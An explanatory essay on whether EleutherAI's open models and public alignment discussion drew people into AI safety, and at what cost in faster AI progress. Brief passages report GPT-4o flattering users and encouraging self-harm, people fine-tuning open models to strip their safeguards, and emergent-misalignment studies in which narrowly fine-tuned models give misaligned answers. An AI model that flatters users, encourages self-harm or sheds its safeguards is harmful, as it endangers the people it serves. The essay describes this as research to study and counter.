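# Do open AI models and public alignment discussion attract safety researchers, and at what cost in faster AI progress?

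## EleutherAI's open models and the question they raised

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that started in 2020 as a volunteer group on Discord, a chat platform. Its members trained large language models and gave them away, while the companies with the best models kept theirs private. Many members also thought that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and they discussed that danger on the same public server where they planned the next model. They said they released the models partly because safety researchers needed models to study. Some members, especially co-founder Connor Leahy, also argued that an open project would bring talented people into safety work. Critics replied that the releases and public discussions also help other people build more powerful AI sooner.

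Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and it is the main branch of AI safety in this dispute. Capabilities research is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more. Several of EleutherAI's members did both.

### Models, weights and access

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training also enables it to answer questions, translate and write computer code. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes them as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI unveiled in 2020, has 175 billion.

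A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API). Users can then send text to the model and get text back, but they can't see what happens in between. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, record its internal computations, fine-tune it (train it further) and pass on copies. Two high-end gaming graphics cards were enough to run the largest model that EleutherAI released in its early years.

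A company has less control over a model once it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

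Strictly, an "open source" model is one whose developer releases the training code and training data as well as the weights, though many people use the phrase for open weights alone. Biderman pointed out in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement to a US Senate forum as the institute's executive director, that anyone can search the training data of EleutherAI's models. Researchers can therefore check whether a model is repeating a passage from its training data or producing something new, which they can't determine from the weights alone.

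### From a chat server to a research institute

Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the Discord server in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI was then giving access only to selected researchers, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The plan grew out of a half-joking exchange on another server, and the group briefly called itself LibreAI, according to a history of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021). Leahy still had free use of Google's AI chips from his 2019 work on a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members about how the group worked, describes the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other disciplines.

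OpenAI had not released the text on which it trained GPT-3, so the group had to collect its own. It built the Pile, more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, legal documents, computer code, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. The paper describing the Pile went online on January 1, 2021, and other developers later trained their own models on the dataset. Around the same time, Leahy told VentureBeat in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that models of this type would become cheap and common whether or not his group released one. He thought the group could have the most influence by letting academics and others with few resources study such models, and by doing its own safety research.

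EleutherAI released its first models, two versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. The group regarded GPT-Neo as a trial run and had kept the finished weights in storage for months, and the public interest surprised them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, came out in June. Ben Wang, who led the work, announced that it performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size.

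GPT-NeoX-20B took longer because of a worldwide shortage of graphics processors. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, supplied the hardware for free on the understanding that the group would publish the weights. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained the model on twelve servers with eight processors each. The group released the weights, training code and evaluation code on 9 February 2022. It also offered partly trained copies, saved at regular intervals, so that others could study how a model changes as it learns.

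| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Size relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | No | 175 billion | 100% |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | under 2% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | about 3% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | about 11% |

Biderman told the Senate forum that three of these models had each been the largest open-source language model when it was released. Phang and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the first two were the largest public English models of GPT-3's general design, excluding an 11-billion-parameter model from another group that performed badly. Both claims are about size among public models. None of the three was at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models in existence at the time. Black and colleagues ranked GPT-NeoX-20B thirteenth in size among models of its kind, public and private, and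 the largest of those had more than 500 billion parameters.

By December, GPT-NeoX-20B had lost its lead among public models. EleutherAI noted in a second retrospective that five were now larger, two more were about the same size, and the biggest matched GPT-3 in size. The group had also gone through a lull between April and July, largely because many of its leading members had left for other employers. This one open project had trained staff for both alignment teams and AI developers. Leahy founded Conjecture, an alignment company that was far more guarded about sharing research. Gao went to OpenAI to continue his alignment work, while Wang went there to work on language models. Most of those with experience of image-generating models joined Stability AI, a company that sells them.

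Biderman drew up a plan to revive the group as a research institute, and activity picked up again from August 2022. EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023 with her in charge. The Decoder reported that twenty researchers could work there full-time, with money or computing power from backers that included Stability AI, CoreWeave and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Since other organisations were now publishing large models, the institute turned to studying them. Its Pythia models, for instance, come with saved checkpoints and a record of the order of each model's training data. Much of the new work was in interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

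In 2026 EleutherAI lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It builds open datasets and training software, studies how models learn, and works on safety, including safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Biderman co-wrote, describes one attempt at such a safeguard. A few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning tend to undo existing safety training, so the team tried removing text on dangerous subjects from the training data, hoping the model would never acquire the knowledge.

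EleutherAI still takes in newcomers. Its first mentored summer programme, in August 2025, drew over 500 applications, when the organisers had expected about 100. They accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end, according to EleutherAI's report of May 2026. Some projects were about interpretability and AI safety, while others had no evident link to either. Of the four papers the report lists, one is about reducing false statements by language models, and the others are about piano music, audio compression and how models handle spatial relations in images.

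### Impressive, open, and publicly discussed

EleutherAI built a model that impressed people, let anyone download the weights, and discussed alignment in public. Any one of these can draw people into the field or speed up AI without the other two, but people who argue about EleutherAI's influence tend to treat its openness as a single cause.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but the model was impressive enough to inspire a group of strangers, EleutherAI, to spend their evenings building a copy. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* later claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done once OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. EleutherAI offered no calculation for the figure and had a release of its own to defend. The mechanism is still plausible, and EleutherAI's own project is an example of it.

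GPT-NeoX-20B was unremarkable by frontier standards, but its open weights were useful to anyone who could not afford to train a model, whatever their purpose. Wes Brown, an engineer, found an earlier EleutherAI model while looking for software that writes stories. He went on to help with the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B and changed career to machine-learning infrastructure. An open model did recruit him, but to building AI systems rather than to safety research. Openness also doesn't by itself bring discussion of alignment. Phang and colleagues compare their group, EleutherAI, with BigScience and LAION, two other open research efforts of the period, and find little or no attention to technical alignment in either.

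Public discussion doesn't require a new model. EleutherAI ran reading groups on alignment, one of them with a curriculum adapted from a course that began in Cambridge. But discussion can also speed up AI progress, because a useful idea posted in a public channel is available to everyone. Phang and colleagues concede that they could weigh the release of a major model carefully but could not vet every conversation on EleutherAI's server in the same way, and they relied on the community's good sense.

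The influence of an impressive closed model, an open project and public discussion can be hard to separate in one person's case. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, wrote in EleutherAI's first-year history that he came to the server because he wanted GPT-3 and had not been given access. He stayed because the replication looked feasible, and the group's talk of alignment then led him to think about AI safety for the first time. He also helped build GPT-NeoX-20B and became the institute's head of engineering. He could fairly be counted as evidence that any of the three attracts recruits, and equally as a gain for capabilities.

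### The trade-off

A release may bring people into alignment who would otherwise have done something else, and it gives both alignment and capabilities researchers a model to experiment on. The capabilities work could lead to acceleration, meaning that AI reaches a given level of capability sooner. Timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches some stated level (usually human level or beyond), would then shorten, and alignment researchers, including the new ones, would have less time to finish their work. People on both sides want differential progress, in which safety advances faster than capabilities and the gap between them narrows. An open release could double the number of alignment researchers and still widen that gap if it sped up capabilities enough. If it sped them up only slightly, a handful of good recruits could justify it.

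Black and colleagues accepted that GPT-NeoX-20B might accelerate capabilities research, but they judged the effect likely to be small and the benefits larger. They said this conclusion depended on the circumstances of that release. Those circumstances have changed. GPT-NeoX-20B came out more than a year and a half after GPT-3 and was about a ninth of its size. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models now trail the frontier by six to twelve months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. The argument for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B therefore does not automatically apply to open models this close to the frontier.

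Open models can also be misused. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, which would do harm even if it did not speed up AI progress.

Four positions have formed around the trade-off:

- Leahy and others at EleutherAI held that open releases and open discussion attract able people to alignment, and that this gain outweighs the small amount of time lost.
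- A second group, which overlaps with the first, rests its case on access: some of the most important alignment research, interpretability above all, requires the weights, so withholding them holds safety back.
- Critics, many of whom work on alignment themselves, believe that openness and public alignment discussion speed up AI more than they help safety.
- Others reject any general rule and would decide each release on its own facts, an approach that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) develops for today's open-weight models.

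## The view that open releases and open discussion recruit alignment researchers

Connor Leahy, by then running Conjecture, made the fullest case for this view in a 2022 interview with the podcast host Michaël Trazzi. Some people who worried about AI risk blamed EleutherAI for speeding up AI. Leahy thought the open project had sped it up only a little, because the big AI companies already understood GPT-3's significance. He also thought the project had made machine-learning researchers take alignment seriously and had led several of its central members to change jobs.

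### From an open model to an alignment job

The argument starts with people who aren't looking for alignment. EleutherAI's plan to build an open copy of GPT-3 was an exciting project in 2020, and anyone could join its server and watch the work. Laurence Golding, a web developer, followed a link from Reddit and spent the next month collecting and processing data, as he wrote in EleutherAI's first-year history. Another member, who goes by Orz, wanted an open-source alternative to GitHub Copilot, a program that helps people write code. Some members joined no project and came to be around people doing advanced research, which EleutherAI considered one of the server's main attractions.

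Once there, newcomers came across alignment whether or not they were interested in it. Phang and colleagues explain that the server had only a few general discussion channels, so conversations on different subjects ran into one another, and nearly all of them were public and searchable. A member called Zermelane described people talking about a good benchmark result and then joking, just as happily, about AGI taking the Earth apart. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as able as people across most intellectual work.)

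Hearing about alignment might not have been enough to make newcomers take it seriously. Leahy contrasted EleutherAI's server with an image of alignment as "some weird thing some people in Berkeley think about". The group's members could train large models, which gave them standing with other machine-learning researchers, and they respected the field's customs. If they treated alignment as a serious subject, a newcomer who admired their engineering had a reason to reconsider it. Leahy said the group had created this atmosphere deliberately. He made a similar appeal to software developers on the Open Source Initiative's podcast *When hackers take on AI*, telling early-career researchers that interpretability and AI safety offered a "massive orchard" of low-hanging fruit. That appeals to people who want to make a name in research, even if they aren't very worried about AI.

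Members also learned to train and run large models. Leahy recalled alignment researchers telling him that he could study GPT-2 instead, and asking him to name three experiments that required something bigger. He said he could have named three but thought the question missed the point, because most of the knowledge that gave him an advantage came from building large models and watching them closely, which neither papers nor API access could replace. Phang and colleagues report that some people with little background in computer science and no research experience were leading projects or doing central work on them within weeks, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

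The last step is moving to a job in alignment. By then, a member may have friends who work on alignment, some understanding of its problems, and experience that an alignment group would pay for. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast episode with Leahy, introduces EleutherAI as a gateway for people interested in machine learning to improve their skills and learn about alignment.

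AI companies can use the same skills. EleutherAI later admitted that it struggled to keep people because it was teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Leahy's argument therefore depends heavily on the server's culture making members care enough about alignment to choose it over the other jobs their new experience opens up.

### Alignment on the server

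In *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI* (2023), Curtis Huebner, one of the three people who took over running EleutherAI in 2023, described how this culture developed. At first the group concentrated on open-source research. Many core members thought alignment was important, but they mostly discussed it in a single channel while they worked on other things. As the server grew, that channel became a set of channels on different parts of the subject, and the core members in particular took alignment more seriously. It eventually became the main concern of much of the leadership.

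The reading groups catered for different levels of experience. One took newer members through an adapted version of a curriculum by Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher. Another followed new work in interpretability and invited authors to present their papers. EleutherAI considered the reading groups its most notable success in alignment education. It also noticed a marked increase in discussion of AI safety in early 2022, on subjects that ranged from interpretability to infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes when the value at stake is unlimited). Some members won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has learned even when it has an incentive not to.

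Huebner's account differs slightly from the founders'. In 2021 they wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation, and Leahy told Trazzi that the alignment culture was intentional. Huebner remembers alignment as a side interest that grew. These accounts can both be true if the founders cared about alignment from the start but spent most of their first year getting the models to train. Huebner's version supports the recruitment argument better, since it describes people becoming more committed while they were on the server. But neither he nor the founders recorded how many people attended the reading groups or what those people did afterwards.

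The server also lost recruits when they found jobs elsewhere. By mid-2022, so many of its alignment researchers had left for Conjecture and OpenAI that EleutherAI felt poorly placed to do alignment research other than interpretability. That was a loss for EleutherAI, but it's also what we'd expect if the recruitment argument is right.

### Four out of five

Leahy said in the interview that five core people at EleutherAI had changed jobs as a direct consequence of it, and that four of them had gone into alignment. He didn't name them.

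He also said he knew professors at several universities who had come to the server because of scaling and then decided that alignment might be important. (Scaling is the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data.) A professor can influence many students, so even a modest change of mind could matter. But Leahy didn't say whether any of the professors had changed what they worked on, and he said only that they now thought alignment "seems important potentially".

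Trazzi changed the four-out-of-five figure when he repeated it in a comment below the interview. He was trying to put numbers on EleutherAI's good and bad effects, and concluded that it was plausibly net positive. One item on his list was that four of the five core people of EleutherAI had changed careers to work on alignment. Leahy's five were only the core people who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, and did not include those who stayed or left for some other reason. Trazzi's version treats the five as the whole core team, which implies that EleutherAI recruited almost all of its core people to alignment.

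Trazzi's version is hard to match to the people involved. A profile of the group on LifeArchitect.ai lists a core team of five: Sid Black, Leo Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy and Stella Biderman. Black, Gao and Leahy, the three founders, all went into alignment, which makes three documented cases out of five. Biderman had offers from language-model companies but stayed to rebuild EleutherAI. EleutherAI's first-year history names Wang as a leader of its work on biology, including an attempt to copy AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Leahy may have had other people in mind.

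### Where the early members went

Readers can trace some early members through EleutherAI's retrospectives and Conjecture's launch announcement, without relying on Leahy's count. This table lists seven people who left for another organisation or started one.

| Person | Went to | Main work there |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture (co-founder) | Alignment |
| Sid Black | Conjecture (co-founder) | Alignment |
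| Gabriel Alfour | Conjecture (co-founder) | Alignment |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Alignment |
| Ben Wang | OpenAI | Language models |
| Louis Castricato | CarperAI (founder) | Tools for training models on human preferences |
| Tanishq Abraham | MedARC (founder) | Biomedical uses of AI |

Four of the seven members in the table went into alignment. The table leaves out members with experience of image-generating models, most of whom went to Stability AI. Including them would lower the proportion, but EleutherAI didn't say how many there were.

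Conjecture is the best evidence for Leahy's argument. *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup* (2022) describes the company's founders and early staff as mostly former members of EleutherAI, the open project, along with some previously independent researchers. The company began with three founders and five employees, and EleutherAI later reported that Conjecture had grown to 18 full-time staff. It studied the internal workings of language models and ran an incubator for new alignment researchers.

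EleutherAI's work also helped Conjecture raise money. Nat Friedman, then chief executive of GitHub, approached EleutherAI in late 2021 because he admired its work. He donated to the group, asked Leahy whether he had ever thought of starting a company, and later invested in Conjecture. Leahy had considered starting a company much earlier but put the idea aside to concentrate on open source. He returned to it partly because volunteers would do the interesting research but leave dull work, such as fixing bugs, undone.

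Gao, by contrast, kept taking part in the alignment discussions on EleutherAI's server after he joined OpenAI. Newcomers could still talk to him there, even though his new employer kept its best models private.

EleutherAI named Conjecture, CarperAI and MedARC as the three most notable groups that left it to form their own organisations. Only Conjecture is clearly an alignment organisation. MedARC applies language models and other new AI techniques to medicine.

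CarperAI is harder to classify. It worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, and it wanted every laboratory, academic or commercial, to be able to use the method. Some researchers count RLHF as alignment because it makes a model behave more as its users want, but it also makes the model a better product. Leahy told Trazzi that making a model more aligned almost always makes it stronger. CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers by the end of 2022, so how it is classified substantially affects any estimate of how many people EleutherAI brought into alignment.

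### Who would have gone into alignment anyway

Leahy's argument depends on releases or discussion drawing in people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. A list of alignment researchers who were once on the server will include some who would have worked on safety anyway.

Leahy is probably one of them. Trazzi mentions that people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first alignment organisations, persuaded Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2. That was in 2019, before EleutherAI existed, so he already knew alignment researchers. Alfour had also become concerned before he joined. According to ivy.fm's *Podcasts about eleutherai*, he ran a cryptocurrency consultancy in France and began to worry about catastrophic risks after using GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model. He decided to work on those risks, studied AI and joined EleutherAI, where he met Leahy, his future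 co-founder.

EleutherAI may still have made a large difference to both of them, since many people who worry about AI never find a job in alignment. When Leahy left, he wrote that EleutherAI had given him the skills and friendships he needed for his next steps. Without it, he might have gone into alignment later or with less experience of large models. That is a gain, but a smaller one than recruiting someone who would otherwise never have considered the field.

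Shivanshu Purohit, the engineer who first thought about AI safety after joining, is a better example of someone who changed his mind because of the server. He later became one of the institute's three leaders and helped to build the Pythia models. But of the ten members who wrote for EleutherAI's first-year history, he is the only one who described becoming interested in safety. The others wrote about the friendships, the jokes, what they had learned and the pleasure of doing something ambitious during the pandemic. Horace He, a developer of AI software, thought the people who stayed had nothing in common except an interest in pushing AI research forward. The ten were celebrating an anniversary, and nobody had asked them about their careers, so some may have left out a change of mind. But if large numbers of newcomers had become interested in alignment through the server, one might expect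 more of the ten to mention it.

An open project can also help researchers do more, a benefit that a count of people changing fields would not measure. Nora Belrose, for example, got involved in EleutherAI's interpretability research after a friend told her about the work in one of its public channels. She took over an unfinished method for reading a model's predictions from its intermediate layers and developed it into several research projects. She wrote that EleutherAI's volunteers and computing power made possible a lot of work that she "definitely couldn't have done otherwise". She did not say whether she would have worked on interpretability somewhere else.

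More recent evidence also concerns skills more than changes of mind. After EleutherAI's summer programme in 2025, one participant became a fellow of MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. He believed that without the programme he might have looked like a physicist following a fashion, rather than an aspiring AI researcher with a strong background in mathematics. Others told EleutherAI that it had helped them find jobs or get into other fellowships. Most participants whose projects led to papers had not published before. The programme evidently helped people who wanted to enter AI research, but these accounts don't show that it made them choose safety.

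All of this evidence comes from people with ties to EleutherAI, and the most important figure comes from Leahy, a founder who was answering criticism of his own project. Five people is a very small sample, and Leahy decided who counted as core and whose job change was a consequence of EleutherAI. His figure leaves out an engineer who learned to train models on the server and went to an AI company, unless he considered that person core. It also leaves out Purohit if he stayed with EleutherAI throughout, although he is the clearest case of someone who came for the models and began to care about safety. The figure could therefore overstate or understate the server's influence. It's reasonable to believe that EleutherAI brought a few able people into alignment, or brought them in sooner, but the figure doesn't show that most of the people EleutherAI influenced went that way.

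### GPT-J and the role of the weights

Leahy told Trazzi that he didn't think releasing GPT-J was a mistake, but that he could be wrong and people who disagreed weren't being unreasonable. He also said that EleutherAI didn't believe in releasing everything. According to him, the group had found at least two ways to make models more capable before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. The group published that later. He strongly disagreed with other open-source groups, some of them offshoots of EleutherAI, that wanted to release models as a matter of principle.

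Leahy defended GPT-J by pointing to safety researchers who had used EleutherAI's models and to the practical knowledge he had taken to Conjecture. He didn't mention recruitment in that defense. He credited the server with changing people's attitudes, because there they could talk to researchers who built models and cared about alignment. His evidence therefore supports open discussion more directly than it supports open weights. The group could in principle have trained GPT-J in public, with everyone free to watch and argue, and then not released the finished model.

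The promise to release the model probably helped attract people to the project, at least at the beginning, though it's hard to know whether they would have come without it. Many of the volunteers were giving up their evenings to make a model that everyone could use, and Purohit first looked at the project because he couldn't get access to GPT-3. CoreWeave's free hardware also depended on the group publishing the weights.

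Leahy's next organisation, Conjecture, recruited without that promise. It kept its research private by default because he expected that work meant to make models safer would sometimes reveal a simple way to make them much more powerful. Conjecture advertised its first jobs in a single post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and Leahy said about one in three applications was really good. A company that kept its research private could evidently find good candidates among people who already cared about alignment. The post was much less likely to reach someone like Orz, who had come to EleutherAI's server for a free coding assistant.

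## The view that alignment research needs open weights

An open model could be worth releasing even if it never persuaded anybody to care about alignment. Many people who already care about it don't work at a company with a frontier model, and they can't do most kinds of alignment research without weights to download. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this case in a 2023 essay. He thought almost every open release up to then had been good for alignment, though he knew many alignment researchers believed the opposite. On this view, open weights bring people into the field by giving them something to work on.

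### Millidge's argument

Millidge expected practical experiments, rather than a theoretical breakthrough, to solve alignment. He was betting on prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods. If he is right, progress on alignment depends on how many people can test ideas on real models.

Those experiments need access to a model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Interpretability researchers read the activations. Others change the activations as the model runs to steer its behavior, or fine-tune the weights. Millidge thought that someone who could only send text to an API and read the reply could do almost nothing to align a model.

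He also thought that most of the people capable of this work were outside the big AI companies. He guessed that the largest companies each had at most about 50 people in their alignment and interpretability teams, or a few hundred in total, while thousands of PhD students and hobbyists could experiment with open models. He expected these outsiders to explore a wider range of ideas, even though a company researcher might get more done than a student, because the companies put large teams on a few projects and follow one another closely.

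He argued that capabilities work depends much less on open weights. A business can build most AI products through an API. Developers who want better models can collect more data or test designs from papers, and they have a commercial reason to pay for this work. Closing off weights would therefore hold back alignment more than capabilities.

Millidge imagined a decree in 2019 that banned anyone from releasing another large model. The last open language model would have been BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. GPT-2, Llama (Meta's language models) and Stable Diffusion (an image generator) would not have been openly released. Researchers could still have studied BERT and older image-recognition networks. But he thought the field would have lost almost all its recent interpretability work on language models, along with the discovery that their internal representations are easy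 to manipulate and the experiments with RLHF that amateurs began after Llama came out.

Some research would have continued with little disruption under the decree. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of studies on what language models know about syntax, found that BERT accounted for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. But syntax is a very different subject from alignment, and the later studies in the review mostly used models that continue a text, as GPT models do. The thought experiment also removes every open model at once. If EleutherAI had withheld only GPT-J, researchers would still have had GPT-2.

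### EleutherAI's case for access

EleutherAI had made a similar argument in 2021, when it explained why it wanted to release a large model. It took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a scaled-up version of existing language models. Research on a model like GPT-3 might then apply to that later, dangerous model. The group considered access to the model itself critical for interpretability, and noted that some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, only become noticeable in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

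The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B set out what alignment researchers might do with the weights. Black and colleagues did not think that this model itself needed aligning. They hoped it would be a public platform for experiments whose results might carry over to later systems, and they suggested five lines of research:

- reverse-engineering the model's internal computations;
- using what the model has learned about human values to judge the behaviour of other AI systems;
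- getting the model to write out its reasoning, so that people can follow it;
- prompting it to simulate an agent with goals, and studying how that agent behaves;
- using it as an assistant in alignment research.

Only the work on internal computations clearly requires weights. Using the model as a judge would probably involve fine-tuning, and researchers could do much of the rest by prompting a closed model, if they could afford it. EleutherAI couldn't afford to run some of its GPT-3 comparison tests through OpenAI's API, so it took those figures from another paper.

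Black and colleagues also believed, like Millidge, that a release helps some people more than others. The companies pushing hardest on capabilities already had stronger models than GPT-NeoX-20B and would gain little from it. Those companies also employed far fewer people on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities, so Black and colleagues expected researchers with less money and equipment to benefit most.

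### Editing a fact in GPT-J

Black and colleagues credited earlier open releases for papers including *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, David Bau of Northeastern University and colleagues wanted to find where a language model stores a fact and then change it.

They did most of the searching in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations as it answered "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value. If the model returned to answering "Seattle", that activation had helped to recall the fact.

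The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in the model's fifteenth layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The team concluded that the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject.

To test this, they treated part of a middle layer as a lookup table. Its weight matrix W takes a vector k, which represents the subject, and returns a vector v, which carries what the model recalls about it. The team found a v that would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, and then changed the weights with this formula:

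W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C summarises the other vectors the layer normally handles, and the team estimated it from Wikipedia text. Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired v and the one W returned. The new matrix W′ gives exactly the desired v for this subject while disturbing other lookups as little as possible. The team named the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

They then tried to insert 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. A good edit should also work when someone rephrases the prompt, and it should not change the model's answers about similar subjects. The table gives each method's success rate on each test, along with a combined score that is low if the method fails any of them.

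| Method on GPT-J | New fact preferred | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unchanged | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with limits on the change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND (a network trained to make edits) | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Nobody could have done this through an ordinary API, since the team had to read and overwrite individual activations and then rewrite part of the model. Three of the four authors had an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation. GPT-J was useful for showing that the method worked on a model four times as large as GPT-2 XL, but it wasn't essential, because the method had already scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL.

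Open weights also let other researchers challenge the explanation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) repeated the editing on EleutherAI's Pythia and on Mamba, a model with a different internal design. It cites earlier evidence that the places this kind of search finds are not necessarily the best places to edit, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the fact where the edit was made.

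### Finding features in Pythia

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a pattern across many neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those patterns from two small Pythia models.

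A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of patterns. It rebuilds each set of activations, x, by adding together a few of them. The team trained it to minimise this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, and c lists how strongly each pattern contributes. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

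The team then had a language model describe each pattern from passages that activated it, and tested how well the description predicted the pattern's activity elsewhere. The patterns scored much better than individual neurons or standard statistical methods in the early layers, but barely better in the last one. Scores varied widely. Of the first five patterns in one layer, one that responded to the letter W scored 0.55, while another, described as actions performed by a subject or object, scored slightly below zero. In a separate test, the team changed which person Pythia predicted would receive something in a sentence, using fewer edits than a standard method.

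The work grew partly out of EleutherAI's server. Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread in a channel for community research, and the project moved there. EleutherAI supplied computing power, and three of the five authors listed it as an affiliation. One person had thought the paper came mostly from Apollo Research, another safety organisation, and questioned whether EleutherAI could claim it. Biderman explained that volunteers could choose to use EleutherAI's name. The server soon had a channel for follow-up projects, with more than half a dozen people working on them. Biderman and Belrose also discussed the paper, among other work, with Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. An open model gave people something to work on together, and their results helped EleutherAI get funding for more research.

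Millidge cited recent progress with this technique as something the field would have lost without open models. He had a stake in the technique, having written a 2022 post on it with Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites that post. Sharkey also co-wrote the Pythia paper.

### What safety researchers use now

Much recent safety research fine-tunes open models and then examines their internals. One example is research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers have produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of open models, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment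 Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained on each of these subjects. They gave misaligned answers between 26.8% and 34.5% of the time on 168 unrelated prompts, each answered eight times.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before this training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. That might eventually help developers spot a problem before they fine-tune a model. The researchers could make these predictions only because they could read the models' activations.

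Researchers also share tools for open models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, cites Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of neural networks. A newcomer can start with these instead of training everything from scratch.

No available count measures what share of safety papers use open weights. The closest is *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Of the 2,328 safety papers it found, nearly half were about either interpretability, the largest subject with 657 papers, or training models to be aligned, with 457. Interpretability needs access to a model's internals, and alignment training usually involves changing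 its weights, so open models probably matter to a large share of these papers. But the classifier read only titles and abstracts, and some authors work at companies with their own models.

The same count supports Millidge's claim that most researchers are outside the big companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as affiliations on 107, 74 and 51 of the safety papers, together at most about a tenth of the total. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that the project could check, only 150 had a link to any safety organisation or funder on its list. The project may have missed about 10% of affiliations, and it leaves out research that companies publish only on their own websites. We also can't tell from the number of papers who made the most important discoveries.

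### Capabilities researchers use weights too

CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from a policy centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. The research in the closed-model papers involved almost nothing except prompting. This supports Millidge's claim that an API is a poor substitute for weights in alignment research.

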